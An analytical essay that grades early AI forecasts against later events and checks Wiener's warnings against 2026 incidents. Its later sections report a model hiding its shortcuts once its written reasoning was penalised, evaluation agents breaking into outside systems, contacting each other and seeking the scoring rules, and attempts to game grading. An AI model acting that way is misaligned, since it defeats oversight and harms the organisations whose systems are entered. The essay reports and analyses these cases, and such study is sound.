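The early forecasters named years but gave almost no probabilities, so nobody can work out Brier scores for them. A grader can still measure how late they were by choosing a rule before looking at the results. A simple rule is to take the forecast in its original wording, find the event that best meets it, note the year, and calculate

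actual wait ÷ predicted wait

A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exactly right, 2 means the event took twice as long as predicted, and anything below 1 means it came early. If a forecaster gave a range, the table uses the midpoint. If nothing had clearly met the prediction's wording by December 2026, the table uses the time elapsed by then, so the ratio can only rise.

| Forecast | Predicted wait (years) | Best match | Actual wait (years) | Ratio |
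|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | 50 | Test of GPT-4.5, 2025 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 10 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 10 | Unit distance disproof, 2026 | 69 | 6.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music that critics value | 10 | No agreed event | Unknown | None |
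| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs | 10 | None | 69 so far | At least 6.9 |
| Wiener's friends, 1959: master-level chess | 10 to 25 | Belle, 1982 | 23 | 1.3 |
| Good, 1959: "a really useful artificial brain" | 20 | ChatGPT, 2022, arguably | 63 | 3.2 |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | 20 | None | 66 so far | At least 3.3 |
| Good, 1962: explosion in science | 16 | None | 64 so far | At least 4.0 |
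| RAND panel, 1964: IQ score above 150 | 26 | None before the 2020s | At least 56 | At least 2.2 |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 35 | None | 61 so far | At least 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967: few compartments of intellect left | 25 to 30 | None | 59 so far | At least 2.1 |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 24 | None | 56 so far | At least 2.3 |
| Michie's survey, 1972: adult human level (median) | 50 | None beyond dispute | 54 so far | At least 1.1 |

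The ratio makes long-range forecasts look better than short-range ones. A fifty-year forecast made in 1950 can't score worse than about 1.5 in 2026, because only 76 years have passed, while a ten-year forecast made in 1957 can score as badly as 6.9. Turing's 1.5 is therefore almost the worst score he could have got. He missed by 25 years, only five fewer than Simon and Newell missed by on chess.

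### Turing's five minutes

In a contest in January 2000, about when the fifty years in Turing's forecast ran out, the judges never mistook a computer for a person. The first good candidates for fulfilling it came more than twenty years later. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a public online test in which interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best set of instructions, for a person in 49.7% of games, and recognised real people as people in only 66%. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the researchers told the model not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths, and it passed as human 54% of the time.

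In both of those tests, the interrogator talked to one candidate at a time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's arrangement, with a person and a machine in the same game. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, allowed five minutes a game, and analysed 1,023 games. When they told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. The interrogators were therefore right in 27% of those games, whereas Turing had predicted that they would be right no more than 70% of the time.

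Turing's forecast was about how well people could program a computer to play the game, and he expected the machine to deceive, so the slang isn't cheating. Without the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 36% of games and were right in the other 64%, which still meets his forecast. The undergraduates alone were right 72% of the time, which just misses it.

The same experiment suggests that Turing set a low bar. Jones and Bergen included a version of ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot of the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak program. They usually could, but the online workers chose ELIZA over a real person in 20 of 73 games. With two more wins it would have reached Turing's 30%. This result may owe more to the interrogators than to ELIZA. In 61% of all games they made small talk, while the few who said something strange, or tried tricks known to confuse language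 models, were right most often.

Turing's other forecast, that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, may have been too cautious. Interrogators in 2025 could ask anything and, like the jury he wanted, were not experts. If their verdicts count, a machine met his standard after 73 years. But Turing mentioned no five-minute limit in 1952, and a jury with a whole afternoon could try many more of the tricks that worked.

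### Two standards of chess

The best early forecast in the table came from Wiener's friends. He reported it in December 1959 without endorsing it. They expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, which meant between 1969 and 1984.

Belle, from Bell Laboratories, was the first machine to play at that level. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's account of the October 1983 world computer championship gives Belle's American rating as 2250, above the 2200 a master needs. Sources disagree about when it became a master. The caption to a Computer History Museum photograph, *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess* (1982), dates its master rating to 1982. In an online forum thread, *Question about Program called Belle*, someone who worked on the rival program Cray Blitz recalls that Belle received its master's certificate at the 1983 championship.

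Both dates can be right. Mackenzie, who played Belle for Princeton in February 1983, writes that it had recently earned the rating, so the rating came months before the October ceremony. Wiener's friends were right with either date, though their prediction would have held up less well if "master" had meant an international title, which takes stronger play than an American master's rating.

Simon and Newell's chess forecast, made two years before Wiener's lecture, was about the world championship. Conversable Economist matches it with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997. The match didn't make Deep Blue the official champion, but the forecast had made an exception for rules barring computers. Kasparov lost fifteen years after Belle received its rating, so anyone who had predicted only that computers would "master chess" could have claimed either date.

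### An important new theorem

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A generous grader could count this as fulfilled in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. That would make the ratio 3.9. But few people outside that branch of algebra had been waiting for the answer, so the theorem may not qualify as important.

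The first result that is hard to dispute came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The result fits the word "discover" well because the model found that the opposite of Erdős's proposal was true.

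More results followed in the autumn. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through the argument, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

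The proof is written in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step, and has no ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. It may be years before anybody understands it, but Simon and Newell's prediction required only discovery and proof.

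The Riemann result is far more famous than the unit distance disproof, but it fits their wording less well. Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, so only the proof was new in 2026, and a person did part of the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions, including a contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. For a grader who insists that the computer work nearly alone, one of OpenAI's results is a better choice, though the year is 2026 whichever result is chosen.

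In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because it needed new insight. They added that the problem's age suggested it probably wouldn't be solved soon. It remained open for another 14 years. This hardly refutes them, since they had said the date was unpredictable, and most AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected a much longer wait for a result of this kind. Their other example, whether P equals NP, was still open in early December 2026. But the contrast they drew between insight and "grind", or predictable hard work, is less clear than it was. If a company can get hundreds of new results by running a model on a list of problems, some insights have begun to depend on how much computing it buys.

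### Music and theories of the mind

The music forecast can't be graded, because Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to accept the music or how many. The forecast was nearly true when Simon made it if the one friendly judge he cited in 1957 is enough, but if most critics have to agree, nobody has polled them.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* quotes the psychology forecast with its usually omitted ending, "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The forecast had failed by its 1967 deadline. As late as 1969, nobody was simulating thought on the computer even at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which one of Simon's allies had helped to found. In the mid-1960s the center's computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, including 56 spent on debugging and maintenance.

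Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon told them he found this explanation convincing. If that acceptance counts as success, it came in about 1980, for a ratio of 2.3. But treating thought as computation is much easier than writing a theory as a program, which most psychologists have never done.

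Simon judged his own predictions far more leniently. In 1998 a computer scientist wrote to ask where he had published the one about chess. Their exchange is preserved as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons, adding in brackets that some people never seem to learn. He didn't explain how he had judged them. He may have been asking whether these things would happen at all, which was the more disputed question in 1957. By that standard he has a fair case, but he had included "within ten years" in all four predictions.

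### Machines as able as people

Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do remained unmet at the end of 2026, 66 years later. By then AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but robots still lagged far behind people at ordinary physical jobs. In *This Could Be Important*, Simon's friend McCorduck remarks that the forecast did not come true in twenty years and "not in fifty", and wonders what drove him to make such claims.

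Good's ultraintelligent machine is further off, because it has to surpass every person at every intellectual activity. A system that beats all mathematicians at one proof but judges a research plan worse than an ordinary researcher doesn't qualify. His earlier phrase, "a really useful artificial brain", is vague enough that ChatGPT might count as one. But Good expected the intelligence explosion to arrive at almost the same time as the useful brain, and it hasn't happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

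The verdict on Minsky's forecast and the 1972 survey depends on what counts as intelligence. Minsky wrote that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. Someone could argue that this became true in 2026, and someone else could list compartments that remain. The disagreement makes little difference to his ratio, which is 2.1 if the forecast has just come true and will keep rising from 2.1 if it hasn't.

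The survey's accuracy depends more on how one judges recent models. Its median answer of fifty years pointed to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so if recent models have an adult's general intelligence, that answer was nearly exact. By a stricter standard, everyone who said fifty years or less was wrong, and the 42% who said more than fifty have not yet been proved wrong. But their answer required little skill, because it covers any date after 2022.

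The RAND panel predicted a machine with an IQ above 150 that could understand questions printed in English. No machine could do this across a whole test before the large language models of the 2020s, so the panel's date was at least 30 years too early.

### The forecasts that people quote

AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, a page on an anonymous website that collects AI predictions, shows how the best-known record gets made. It quotes Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, marks it "Closed", and explains that no machine could do this by 1985. It omits the surrounding passage, in which Simon listed jobs that people would keep. It also dates the forecast to 1965, when the sentence appeared in a book, though Muehlhauser traced it to 1960. The verdict is right, but readers who see only such pages will conclude that everybody in the field was this wrong.

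The four best-known failures in the table (Simon and Newell on chess, Simon on work, Good on 1978, and Minsky) have ratios from 2.1 to 4. Three other forecasts, Turing's five-minute test, the one by Wiener's friends and the 1972 survey, have ratios between 1.1 and 1.5. Turing's test and the 1972 survey look good partly because their forecasts were for fifty years ahead, which limits how high their ratios could be by now. A forecast like the one by Wiener's friends could have reached 3.8 by now, but theirs came true within its range.

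Obscure forecasts aren't always more accurate, though. Dreyfus found two that had already failed by 1965. Nobody kept a full list of early forecasts, and such a list might make the record look better or worse than the famous forecasts do.

Even careful writers can make an old forecast bolder than it was. Armstrong and Sotala give Turing's as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000" in their list of types of prediction, although their introduction mentions the 30% rate. A machine that fooled 35% of interrogators in 2000 would have fulfilled Turing's original forecast but not the bolder version.

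### Whether the harm followed

Most of the warnings have no date, so a grader has to check first whether the condition was met and then whether the harm followed. Wiener's warning about jobs is the easiest to grade because he gave a date. In 1950 he predicted unemployment worse than that of the 1930s within ten to twenty years. Factories and offices automated a great deal in the following decades, but unemployment that bad never came. His forecast was wrong, though he may yet be right about a later wave of machines.

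Turing warned that machines which outthink people should be expected to take control. His warning is untested, because no machine yet outthinks people in general, and he allowed a thousand years for the danger to arise. The Lake Como group's 1972 list has held up better. Powell notes that some of the harms on it did occur.

Wiener's 1960 warning deserves the closest look because people can now check its parts against real machines. He warned that a machine might be given the wrong purpose, that its actions might be too fast or irrevocable to correct, and that nobody might have the information needed to stop it.

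### A penalty in the wrong place

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn what the model is doing. Developers also penalise shortcuts in training, such as satisfying a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied this penalty to the written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but it hadn't become that much more honest in its work, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

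This is the same problem as in the bottle factory, but with better instruments. Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but during that run it was in effect rewarding fewer mentions of shortcuts. Mentions had tracked actual shortcuts well enough until training put pressure on the mentions.

The case also fits Wiener's comparison with ataxia, in which the muscles work but the signals fail. A model's written reasoning is one of the few ways people can notice that it is going wrong. The misplaced penalty damaged that signal, but people could still switch the model off.

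The rest of Wiener's disaster did not happen, however. The machine had done nothing irrevocable, and Google noticed, worked out what had happened, and published the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The case is very good evidence that capable people can specify the wrong purpose without meaning to, but it doesn't show that they can't recover.

### Agents outside their tests

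Two accounts from 2026 come closer to the irrevocable part of the warning. In August, METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found that agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In September, Anthropic published its own assessment of four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during such tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

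Wiener described a machine that wins "a nominal victory on points" at the expense of what its owners want. Agents that search for the scoring system are a good example. Nobody at either company wanted a break-in, which people can't undo even if they repair the damage.

The cases are weaker support for Wiener's point about speed. In Anthropic's tests, the people in charge wrongly thought the machine was in a sealed room, and they would have had the same trouble with a slow machine. Wiener's remark that a person needs to know when to use the switch fits these tests better than his example of the driver who brakes after hitting the wall.

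The cases also do not show machines that wanted power, which is what the stories about genies and slaves suggest. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Samuel's 1960 account, in which a machine's apparent intentions all derive from aims that people gave it, fits these agents fairly well, though he took more comfort from it than he should have.

### How far Good's explosion has got

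Good's argument depends on machines becoming better than people at designing machines. Nobody could test that step for most of the time since 1965, but there are now benchmarks for parts of it.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On each of eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding program runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the model has used 40 hours on a high-end chip or 120 hours have passed. Every model uses the same coding program, so differences in coding ability don't affect the results. The score is a multiplier on computing, so a researcher who reaches an expert's result with half the computing scores 2.

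Compared with the best attempt on each problem by 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead may be large or small. Good's premise seems to have come true for this one part of research.

The pace of progress from there is disputed, and Sherburn's own results support both sides. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by the final score, progress has not accelerated, and the doubling time is 14.6 months. Over a year, doubling every three months means a sixteenfold gain, while doubling every 14.6 months means less than a twofold gain.

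Both measures can be accurate. Suppose that on some problem each extra point takes ten times as much computing as the last. A model that finishes one point ahead of its rival could have matched the rival's score with a tenth of the computing, so a one-point lead counts as a tenfold gain in efficiency. When results get harder to improve, small gains in quality appear as large gains in efficiency. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will look at the efficiency, because it works like a larger supply of chips, while someone who doubts it will ask how much better the resulting machines are. Good's argument needs each machine to be a substantially better designer than the last, so the final scores seem more relevant to it.

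A researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on, but *TasteVal* supplies the problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to that choice in *TASTE*. They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had a firm preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues put the figure for human researchers at 77%, and guessing gives 50%. Because the test measures agreement with people, a model with better judgment than theirs would also lose points when it disagreed with them, but nobody has shown that this explains the gap.

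One slow stage can limit the speed of a whole project. If machines did three-quarters of a research project instantly but people still needed their usual time for the other quarter, the project would go four times as fast, which is a large speedup but not an explosion.

Evaluators now examine whether each new model could speed up AI research. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate the company's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR used five tasks over ten business days, called its evaluation preliminary, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. This is limited evidence on so large a question, though Good had none to draw on in 1965.

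AI's success in mathematics may be a misleading guide to its progress elsewhere. Williams asks whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof shows what a model can do when a computer can check every step within a day. But someone designing a better AI system has to train it to find out whether it is better, which takes chips, money and time. One of Good's editors made much the same objection in 1962.

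### Reasons to discount the matches

A sceptic can fairly say that Wiener was worried about a different sort of machine, one that followed its program literally and made bottles because it was programmed to. Today's language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and one that ran a bottle factory would very probably ask what to do about the unsold stock. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that a system which took commands too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

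This is a strong answer to the monkey's paw, and it explains why most people's daily use of these models looks nothing like Wiener's examples. It works less well against the Google case, where the mistake was in what the training rewarded rather than in how the model read an instruction. A model can understand what people want while training pushes it towards something else. The agents that broke out of their tests were also doing their task well, rather than doing minor jobs badly, and that is why it mattered where they did it.

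People have also intervened. Google found its error, and the companies whose agents had broken out learned of it and investigated. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. Wiener warned only about machines that people can't efficiently interfere with, and that wording excludes nearly all of the machines of 2026. The known cases are a poor sample, because ordinary good behaviour doesn't make news and failures that nobody noticed can't be reported.

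A similarity between an old text and a new event is weak evidence of a prediction, because there are so many of both. Turing told his audience in 1951 that machines could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and in 2026 METR found agents doing something similar when they were meant to be isolated. But Turing was explaining why machines would soon become cleverer than people, so his remark doesn't predict how a test might fail. Wiener's case is better, since he said which elements had to be present and a grader can count them. The Google run has the wrong purpose and some of the lost information. The break-ins have those and an irreversible act, though people were not helpless to stop it. Counting any machine that does something its owners didn't want would make Čapek's robots as good a prediction of 2026 as Wiener's warning.
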